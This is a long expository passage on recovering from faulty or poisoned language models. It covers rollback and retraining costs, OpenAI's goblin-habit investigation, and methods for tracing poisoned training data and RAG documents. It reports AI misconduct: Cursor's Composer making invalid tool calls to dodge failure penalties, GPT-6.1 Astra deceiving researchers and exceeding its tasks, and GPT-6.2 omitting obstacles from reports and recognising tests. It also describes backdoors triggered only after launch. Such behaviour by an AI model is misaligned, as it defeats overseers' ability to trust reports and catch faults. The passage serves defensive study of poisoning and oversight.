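Here x is the user's request and y is the response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between tokens multiply. If the clean model gives each token a probability only 1% higher, the ratio for a response of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. A handful of responses could then dominate the update. Developers can cap the ratio, but this makes the correction less accurate.

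The operator could instead discard all the later data and let users generate more with the restored version. If updates continue at the same pace, catching up takes about as long as the harm went unnoticed, which is three days for 14 updates and three months for 432. Users have a weaker model in the meantime, and an attacker who still has an account can try again.

Some faults can be fixed without a rollback. Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward again.

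Further training could correct both habits. Unlike a backdoor, they appeared in everyday use, so each new batch of data contained examples to penalise.

### When every saved version is poisoned

If the poison entered during pretraining, no post-trained version is clean. The developer might have a checkpoint from partway through pretraining. But if the attacker scattered 250 documents at random, the first would on average appear only 0.4% of the way through, so the developer would have to start almost from the beginning.

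Cursor could not do even that alone, because it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 uses the same open checkpoint, so going back to Composer 2 might not remove a backdoor in that checkpoint.

Starting again is expensive for the largest models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4. Epoch AI multiplied about 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. The number of hours is quite uncertain because it is based largely on vague public statements from xAI. In an earlier analysis of 45 leading models, Epoch AI found that training costs were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training a similarly prominent model a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion.

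A word-count spam filter costs almost nothing to rebuild. Suppose a rented computer costs ten cents an hour and processes ten messages a second. It can rebuild a filter from 10,000 messages in about 17 minutes for less than three cents. Training Grok 4 costs more than ten billion times as much. The main expense for the filter is the time people spend checking labels, which comes to about five and a half hours at two seconds per message.

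Much of this gap comes from size, since a small language model is also fairly cheap to retrain. A large email provider would pay far more than three cents to retrain its spam filter, but counting words would still take far less computing power than training Grok 4.

Retraining a language model should at least cost less than developing it did. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 to the final runs for its released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. A developer who repeats a run already knows which methods work and can skip most of the experiments, but should also replace any artificial data that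 a poisoned model wrote.

The richest developers could afford to repeat a large training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and repeating a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about 5% of that. The delay might be harder to accept, because 100,000 chips running without a break would need more than three months to do the 246 million hours of work, and they couldn't train a new model during that time.

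### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user because the model ran on servers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can only take down the faulty files and publish a corrected version. Anyone who has already downloaded the faulty version can keep running it, including people who have built other models from it.

If 10,000 people have downloaded a poisoned coding model and 90% replace it after a warning, 1,000 poisoned copies are still in use. The developer may have no way to contact their owners.

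### Stopping a version before launch

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. In September 2026, it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

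*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. NPR calls the decision a delay, whereas CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release it. In November, OpenAI launched a different version, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

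Stopping a model before launch is less disruptive than a rollback. As with Gmail's pre-launch checks, the operator keeps the current version in service, and the public never encounters the fault. OpenAI still lost the October launch and the improvements it expected from the model, especially in working without human help.

Holding back one version doesn't guarantee that the next will be free of its faults. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 starting from the weights of GPT-6.1, it would have had to remove the unwanted behaviour by further training. Some traits carry over between OpenAI's models, including an odd habit of mentioning goblins. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new version. GPT-6.2 scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already in service, on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known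 obstacles when reporting on its work.

OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 because the misbehaviour appeared in its own tests. Such tests may become less reliable, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use could misbehave only after launch, much like a backdoored model whose trigger the testers don't have.

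## OpenAI's goblin habit: tracing a quirk across model versions

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with either. The habit was an accident of training and mostly harmless. It matters because OpenAI traced it to a cause and described the search in public, which is rare. Pearl (2026) explains in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI now tries to publish reports of its models' misbehaviour quickly, whether or not it has fully explained what happened.

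### From a word count to a reward signal

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and a few months passed before the company investigated further.

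In March 2026, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. OpenAI now found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities, whose system prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing mentions by responses for each group gives the ratio

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}\approx 78$$

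On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had just picked up a trend from the internet.

A playful prompt naturally produces playful words, but it does not explain why the goblins multiplied from one version to the next. OpenAI suspected the training behind the personalities. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, the comparison amounts to

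$$U=\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}$$

where the first term is the average score of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and the second is the average score of answers to the same task without those words. One signal stood out, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. A signal indifferent to them would have leaned their way in about half.

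The 76.2% figure measures how often the signal favoured these answers, not by how much. Answers with goblins may also have been funnier, so the word itself may not have caused the higher scores. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and score it again, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Whether the word or the humour raised the scores hardly matters for the repair, because training makes the word more common either way.

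### How a word can spread without being the target

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that become more common only because they accompany high reward. Let s be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait, T, then changes by

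$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The covariance is positive if the step favours answers with the trait, for whatever reason. Suppose 1% of answers contain "goblin" and each step makes those answers 5% more likely. After one step the share is 1.05%, and after 50 steps at the same rate it is 11.5%. If no answer contained the word to begin with, the share would stay at zero.

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time, no better than chance, wrong ones did not sway the trained model. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. In those runs, agreeing with the suggestion during training usually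 meant giving the correct answer and so earning the reward.

The third run used the same settings but turned out differently, so the developer could not have predicted the habit from the reward alone. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. They recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, which requires deciding beforehand which traits to look for.

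### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as the model mentioned goblins more often with that prompt during training, its mentions of them without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion.

If the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin tripled from 1% to 3%, the same relative increase would raise a share 78 times smaller from about 0.013% to 0.038%. Nerdy would still produce two thirds of all the goblins. The habit could therefore spread to every user while remaining concentrated in one personality.

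The goblin habit led outside researchers to study when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin". They kept the system prompt fixed during training, then tested the model under that prompt and others. When trained with the bland prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Habits learned under more distinctive prompts tended to spread less to other prompts.

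Their explanation is that a model's default persona influences all its others. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the shared part, and the habit spreads. If so, goblin mentions learned under a style as distinctive as Nerdy should have stayed mostly within that style, which fits the 78-fold difference. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the habit, whereas OpenAI's models picked it up in reinforcement learning.

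They also found that earlier training affects how far later habits spread. They measured the gap between how often a behaviour occurred under its training prompt and under other prompts, so a smaller gap means the behaviour spread more. For sycophancy, the gap was 20.7 percentage points in a fresh model but 7.4 in a model first trained to mention goblins under the default prompt. An odd habit in one version might therefore make whatever the next round of training teaches spread more widely, even if it is a different habit.

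### From one version to the next

Developers often use a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and training on them makes the model even more likely to use the word.

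A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A simple calculation shows why reuse is most troublesome in combination with a reward. Let m be the share of answers with a goblin in one version, r the share of fine-tuning examples that this version wrote, and g the factor by which rewards then multiply the habit. If the other examples contain no goblins, and the next model initially uses the word as often as its examples do, then

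$$m_{\text{next}}=g\,r\,m$$

With r = 0.5 and g = 3, the share rises from 1% to 1.5%, then 2.25%. Without the reward, g is 1 and the share halves with every version, like the labelling errors that one spam filter passes to the next. Removing both the reward and the goblin examples stops the inheritance through the data at once. The calculation leaves out anything the next model inherits through its weights.

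GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit could persist without the Nerdy personality. It never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. But reused answers may not have been the only cause. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the problem, so the faulty reward may still have been in use, and the model may have started from weights that already had the habit. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the goblin examples, which would have shown how much those examples contributed.

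If reused answers did contribute, starting post-training afresh from a clean base would not have been enough to remove the habit.

### The repair and the model that missed it

OpenAI retired Nerdy on 17 March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) gave simpler options and better responses as the reasons for the retirement and did not mention goblins.

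Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 then dropped, but the model could still have had the habit. If the former Nerdy users got goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds with no change to the weights.

Filtering by word is an imprecise fix because it can also discard a good story about goblins. The loss is small for a rare word, but if the unwanted behaviour had involved a common word such as "file", the same filter would have removed much of the useful data.

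None of this came in time for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI began testing that model in Codex, employees immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and the company added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

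As with GPT-4o's flattery, the new prompt did not change the model's weights. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) describes ChatGPT bringing up a "filesystem goblin" and a "spreadsheet goblin" during a long conversation about a presentation, days after OpenAI had explained the problem. This one user's experience suggests that the habit was still there, but it does not test the instruction in Codex because it happened in ChatGPT.

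It is unclear how well the repair worked in models trained after it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

### How long the tracing took

OpenAI does not say on what day it found the cause, but the published dates set some limits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 launches, and OpenAI first counts the goblins |
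| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking arrives in ChatGPT |
| 11 March 2026 | GPT-5.1 leaves ChatGPT |
| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI retires Nerdy |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

OpenAI probably took four to six months to get from the first count to a known cause. The active search was shorter. If it began when GPT-5.4 launched and its findings led OpenAI to retire Nerdy, the first useful lead came within 12 days. The full explanation was public 55 days after the launch.

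Most of the delay therefore came before anyone thought the goblins were worth investigating. By the time OpenAI retired Nerdy, it had already withdrawn GPT-5.1, the model in which it first measured the problem, but later versions had the habit too. A spam filter rebuilt on a sliding window of recent mail would have lost a similar quirk over those months without any investigation, provided that the old filter had not labelled the new mail.

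### Searching without a word to count

People outside OpenAI had much less evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written just before the company's explanation appeared, describes an hour of trying to provoke the habit with short questions. Asked ten times to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The author took such results as evidence against a fault in reward training and leaned towards a quirk of coding personas as the explanation.

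The prompts were poorly suited to revealing the habit, which appeared mainly in figures of speech. Ten attempts are also too few, because a word that appears in 1% of answers will be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. Arena, a site where people compare models, could confirm the rise from its large volume of conversations, but only OpenAI had the training answers and their reward scores.

OpenAI's search depended on having a word to count. OpenAI used the word to detect the rise, link it to one personality and divide the training answers into two groups for the audit. A developer could automate the first step by checking every word for a suspicious link to reward. With 50,000 words and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 2,500 would look suspicious by chance, so the threshold would have to be nearer one in a million. Such a search might well have found the goblin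 habit earlier.

The audit would miss a backdoor that activates only on a trigger absent from the training tasks, because it would have no malicious answers to compare. An attacker who confines the behaviour more tightly to the trigger leaves less for the audit to find. Zhao and colleagues developed a training penalty that keeps a habit from spreading beyond its own prompt. When they applied it to backdoors, the models misbehaved less without the trigger and about as often with it.

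An attacker's influence could still pass from one model version to the next, as the goblin habit may have. Suppose poisoned web text has taught a model to favour one brand. If the developer uses some of that model's answers to train the next version, the new model learns the preference from them, even if it starts from clean weights. A backdoor with a rare trigger would pass on less easily, because the poisoned model answers ordinary prompts normally. But a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a folder name, could set off the malicious command while the model is writing training examples. The goblin habit makes this route plausible, but no attacker caused it, so it doesn't show that anyone has used the route.

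## Finding the training examples behind a bad output

OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit by counting a word, but after an attack, a developer may have only one bad output and a training set with millions of examples, any of which could have contributed to it. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed an early method for searching such a set. They tested it on classifiers, which choose a label for an image or file, not on language models.

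Shan and colleagues search for the poisoned examples by starting with the whole training set and discarding large groups that do not help to explain the error. Removing one example at a time and retraining the model to see whether the error disappears would take 50,000 training runs for 50,000 images. It would also probably fail, because poisoned examples usually jointly cause the error, and the others would still cause it after one was removed. Testing every possible group is not feasible either, since even 50 examples form more than a million billion groups.

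### Discarding the innocent examples

Suppose a poisoned model mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The investigator has that image, the wrong label, the model and all its training data.

For each training example, the investigator calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model were trained to give every label the same probability for that example. Examples with similar effects on the model produce similar changes. A standard clustering algorithm uses these changes to sort the examples into two groups.

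The investigator then makes a copy of the model forget one of the groups. Further training pushes the copy towards equal probabilities on that group while preserving its answers on everything else. Let p be the probability that the original model gives to the wrong label, and p′ the probability that the copy gives to it. The two losses are

$$L=-\ln p,\qquad L'=-\ln p'$$

If L′ is no higher than L, forgetting the group did not weaken the error, so the investigator rules the group out. The investigator then sorts the remaining examples into two new groups and repeats the test until no more can be ruled out. The examples left at the end are the suspected poison.

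In one experiment, the loss before any forgetting averaged 0.09, equivalent to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98%, presumably because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining training data. Forgetting a poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91, or 0.1%, so the two kinds of group were easy to tell apart.

The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the examples slightly but leaves their labels correct.

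| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on small images | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square on larger images | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised trigger on faces | 2.62 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses on faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label attack on small images | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
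| Clean-label attack on a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In the first row, the attacker had poisoned 5,000 images. The method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. The poisoned images it missed tended to contribute less to the attack. In the eyeglasses attack, removing only the missed images and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned images at random lowered it by 1.02%.

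All these times are for a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). The time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a billion examples would take about 55 days at the speed of the largest test. A language model would take far longer per example because it has many more weights.

### Unbalanced data and deliberate evasion

Shan and colleagues tried to defeat their own method. In one attempt, they added harmless images to fill the gap between the poisoned and clean groups. They say that no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by as much as 4%, but one of their tables shows precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1%. By then, the extra images had also cut the attack's success rate to 21%, making the attack much less effective and only slightly harder to trace.

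Ordinary data can cause more trouble than these countermeasures did. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the method on an unbalanced set of images, where the attacker's chosen label was one of the more common ones. The method still found all the poisoned images, but it also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. Since 10% of the images were poisoned, only about 37% of the flagged images were poison.

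This is probably because honest examples of a common label also push the model towards that label. Jia and colleagues correct for this with a second, harmless input that they pair with the same label. They measure how much each training example contributes to the model's answer on both inputs. Honest examples of the label contribute to both answers, while poisoned examples contribute mainly to the bad output. This correction lowered the false positive rate to 0.8%, but it missed 0.5% of the poison.

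This was a single test on one set of images, run by researchers with a rival method. The result is still a concern for language models, because their training text is very unbalanced. For example, if poison makes a coding agent issue a malicious download command, thousands of legitimate pages about downloading files may also have made such commands more likely.

### Estimating the effect of one example

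Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing, without any retraining. Let g_i be the gradient of the model's loss on training example i, and g_out the gradient of its loss on the bad output. With n training examples, removing example i would raise the loss on the bad output by roughly

$$\Delta L_i\approx\frac{1}{n}\;g_{\text{out}}\cdot\left(H^{-1}g_i\right)$$

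A large positive value means the example supported the bad output. Without H, the value would be the same kind of dot product that Zhan and colleagues used to explain why clean training can miss a backdoor.

The Hessian, H, measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the curvature for a weight is high, removing one training example hardly moves that weight because the other examples hold it in place.

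Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 1 for the first and 100 for the second. The bad output's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (1, 0), and example B's is (0, 10). The dot product with the bad output's gradient is 1 for A and 10 for B, so B seems ten times as influential. Dividing each weight's term by its curvature gives 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is more influential.

Influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian alone would fill two billion gigabytes at two bytes per entry. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on 50,000 images, precision and recall were both below 69%. On the larger image set, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

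Researchers therefore simplify the formula. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists several approaches, including approximating the Hessian and compressing the gradients. A method called TracIn leaves out curvature.

Poisoned examples work as a group, and a better Hessian would not solve that problem. If an attacker plants 250 similar documents, each may have only a small influence by itself. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also reports that redundant documents make attribution less accurate, which suggests that an attack built on repetition would be harder to trace.

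### Watching the influence collapse

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Δ-Influence* that plain influence scores for image classifiers often missed the poisoned training examples. They got better results by measuring how the scores changed when they altered the bad output.

One method starts with an image that the poisoned model gets wrong. The investigator blurs, rotates or recolours it and pairs it with a random label, then recalculates the influence of every training example. These changes break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the influence of poisoned examples falls sharply, while that of clean examples shows no clear trend. The investigator repeats this with several alterations and flags the examples whose influence falls nearly every time.

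Li and colleagues tested three attacks on each of two image sets. Precision was only 2% to 37%, and recall ranged from 19% to 100%. Yet retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. The best of the other methods they tried did so in three. They did not test Poison Forensics.

In one case, the attacker had poisoned 500 of 50,000 images. The method found all 500 but also flagged about 3,300 clean images. Losing 7% of the clean data hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, so the result was good enough for repairing the model. It would be a bad basis for banning the people who supplied the images, since about 87% of the accusations would be false.

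Low recall was sometimes harmless too. In one clean-label attack, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but retraining without those images and the clean ones flagged with them stopped the attack completely. When the other 80.6% of the poison was removed instead, the attack still worked every time. But a developer has to find nearly all the poison when an attack uses a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

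Tracing can be more precise when it starts from several bad outputs. On a third image set, precision against a patch trigger rose from 49.0% with one bad output to 66.7% with five, but using ten hardly improved it further. The type of evidence also matters. In one test, Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of a bad output, and retraining without the examples they found left the attack fully effective.

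### Ranking contributors instead of examples

If several organisations supply the training data, an investigator may only need to know which of them supplied the poisoned data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for organisations, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without revealing their data to one another.

Their system compares each training example's gradient with the bad output's gradient at several checkpoints. It uses cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the gradients and not on their lengths. If c_t(z) is the similarity for example z at checkpoint t, and η_t is the learning rate at that point, the example's score is

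$$q(z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,c_t(z)$$

A contributor's score is the average score of its k most suspicious examples, and k = 32 worked well in several tests. Averaging over all the examples would hide a small attack. If 32 of a contributor's 10,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9, and the rest score zero, the overall average is about 0.003, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9.

Another approach removes one contributor's influence from the model at a time and checks whether the error disappears. It tends to fail if two contributors supply the same poison, because removing one's influence leaves the other's. A gradient comparison at a fixed checkpoint does not have this problem, because an example's score does not depend on how many copies exist.

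Rose and colleagues tested the system with ten contributors and set a threshold meant to flag at most 0.1% of honest ones as malicious. The table shows the share of malicious contributors it caught in three attacks on an image classifier.

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch as a trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels on one subgroup of images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
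| Clean-label attack | 50.0% | 0% |

Spreading the poison over more contributors helped the attacker. Limiting how much each account can contribute may therefore make tracing harder, because it pushes an attacker to use more accounts.

The zero in the last row makes the system look worse than it was. In that test, a malicious contributor always ranked first, but the score was too low for an automatic accusation. An investigator with time to examine the top few contributors could have found the source.

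### Tracing an answer to a retrieved document

Some assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents in a database and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker who adds false documents to the database can change the answers without changing the model's weights.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method for tracing such attacks. A user reports a question and a bad answer. The system retrieves the five most relevant documents and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer. It removes the documents that do and searches again until it has five that do not. If the attacker planted five documents and they rank highest, the system checks only about ten.

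Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three databases. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the documents correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the harmless ones and missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Deleting the poisoned documents also repairs the system without retraining, because nothing from them has entered the model's weights. The next time a user asks the question, the model answers from the remaining documents.

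If the bad answer persists after the deletion, the cause is probably the model itself, not the database. The method works only on targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. An attack that causes random mistakes leaves too little information connecting the answers to the documents.

RAGForensics relies on users to report bad answers honestly. It instructs the language model to judge only whether a document encourages the reported answer, not whether the answer is correct. A malicious user could therefore report a correct answer as wrong and get accurate documents deleted, much as spammers misuse Gmail's "Not Spam" button. The operator could prevent this by having a person check the answer before any documents are deleted.

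### Attribution in large language models

When the harm is in a language model's weights, there is no short list of retrieved documents to check. *Influcoder* (2026) explains that influence methods need a gradient for every training example and every output under investigation, so the computation required grows with the number of each.

Some methods save work by storing compressed gradients and reusing them for later investigations. According to *LoRIF* (2026), loading those gradients takes about 96% of the time for each query, and compressing them further makes the results less accurate. *LoRIF* stores them more compactly. It was the first influence method of this kind to handle a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples without recalculating the gradients each time.

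*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same form of compression to look for the training documents that make a model less safe. The full gradients would be too large to store for every document, so the method stores 64 numbers per layer for each one, compared with 1,024 for a less compact form of the same gradient. The table gives rough storage sizes and loading times for a model with 100 such layers, at four bytes per number and a loading speed of five gigabytes per second.

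| Training documents | Numbers per layer | Storage | Loading time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | 64 | 97 gigabytes | 19 seconds |
| 3.8 million | 1,024 | 1.6 terabytes | 5 minutes |
| 1 billion | 64 | 26 terabytes | 85 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1,024 | 410 terabytes | 23 hours |

These costs are manageable for a large developer, although calculating a billion gradients in the first place would be much more expensive.

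Other researchers avoid comparing stored gradients. *Influcoder* trains a small model to imitate the rankings the gradients would give. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards the bad output and another away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their losses change. This method needs no Hessian, but the investigator has to run both copies on all the training data for each new output.

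It is less clear how well these methods would find an attacker's documents. *Influcoder* reports that influence methods do well at finding toxic examples and the sources of factual claims, but nobody has tried to hide the examples in those tasks. The strongest evidence on planted poison still comes from classifiers. Rose and colleagues, for instance, gave a film review classifier a backdoor triggered by a style of writing, and their system caught 81% of the malicious contributors.

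The number of documents makes the task harder. Suppose an attacker hides 250 documents among a billion, and a method finds all 250 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The investigator then has a million clean documents to sort through, about 4,000 for each poisoned one. Existing tests do not show which method would do best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that the tests have conflicting results and differ in too many ways to explain why.

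If the trigger is known from the incident, a text search may be the best place to start. Searching for "Quartz ledger:" would take far less computation than comparing gradients and would return few false matches. Searching for a common folder name would return many more, but the investigator could then rank only the matching pages by influence. Text search would not help with a trigger such as a writing style or the length of the input.

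### Records that make tracing possible

After finding a poisoned example, the developer still needs records of where the data came from to identify who supplied it. A spam filter's records can consist of the message, its label, the account that supplied the label and the date. If everything except the message takes 100 bytes per report, a billion reports take 100 gigabytes plus the space for the messages.

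One update to a language model may combine web text, user feedback and examples written by earlier models, and each requires different records. The developer also needs records of the training itself and of any incidents.

| Record | How it helps | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| A dated copy of each web page, with its address | Preserves the poison after the page changes | May keep personal information that its owner has deleted |
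| The account behind each rating, with the conversation | Shows whether a few accounts supplied most of the bad feedback | Links people to private conversations |
| The model version and prompt behind each model-written example | Lets an investigator follow a behaviour back to an earlier version | Requires the earlier version's records as well |
| Checkpoints, learning rates and the order of the training data | Shows when a behaviour appeared and allows influence calculations | Large files that may reveal training data |
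| The full input and output of each incident, with the model version and any retrieved documents | Preserves the trigger | May contain passwords or other secrets |

Model-written data are the hardest to trace because an investigator may have to work back through several versions. If the chance of identifying the right source is 90% at each step, the chance of getting three steps right is about 73%. A missing record at any step can end the search.

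Checkpoints take up the most space. Jia and colleagues studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only their changes to its weights. Storing these changes took 3 to 22 gigabytes for their small models. One copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 checkpoints would take 14 terabytes. Storing a separate set of changes from each of 100 participants at every checkpoint would take 1,400 terabytes. A developer may need fewer than 100 checkpoints. In one test by Jia and colleagues, tracing was 97% accurate with ten checkpoints and 100% accurate with 50.

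Privacy rules may require a developer to delete training data before anyone discovers an attack. Rose and colleagues' system stores compressed gradients, so it can still trace an attack after the contributors' data are gone. But the gradients come from the data and may reveal something about them. Jia and colleagues warn that stored checkpoints create a similar risk if someone breaks into the server after training. Rose and colleagues report scores only for contributors, because scores for individual examples might reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

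A developer could replace account names with codes and store the key separately. Investigators could then see that 500 suspicious ratings came from the same account without learning whose it was. But the developer must keep the records long enough for an investigation. OpenAI probably took four to six months to explain the goblins, so a company that deleted its feedback records after 90 days might have lost the evidence by then.

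The records must also be hard to alter, since an attacker who can insert poison into a training pipeline may be able to change its logs too. Shan and colleagues also describe a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs a bad output so that the tracing method blames an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. During that check, a developer can safely leave the suspected supplier's data out of the next training run, because if the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses only some useful data.
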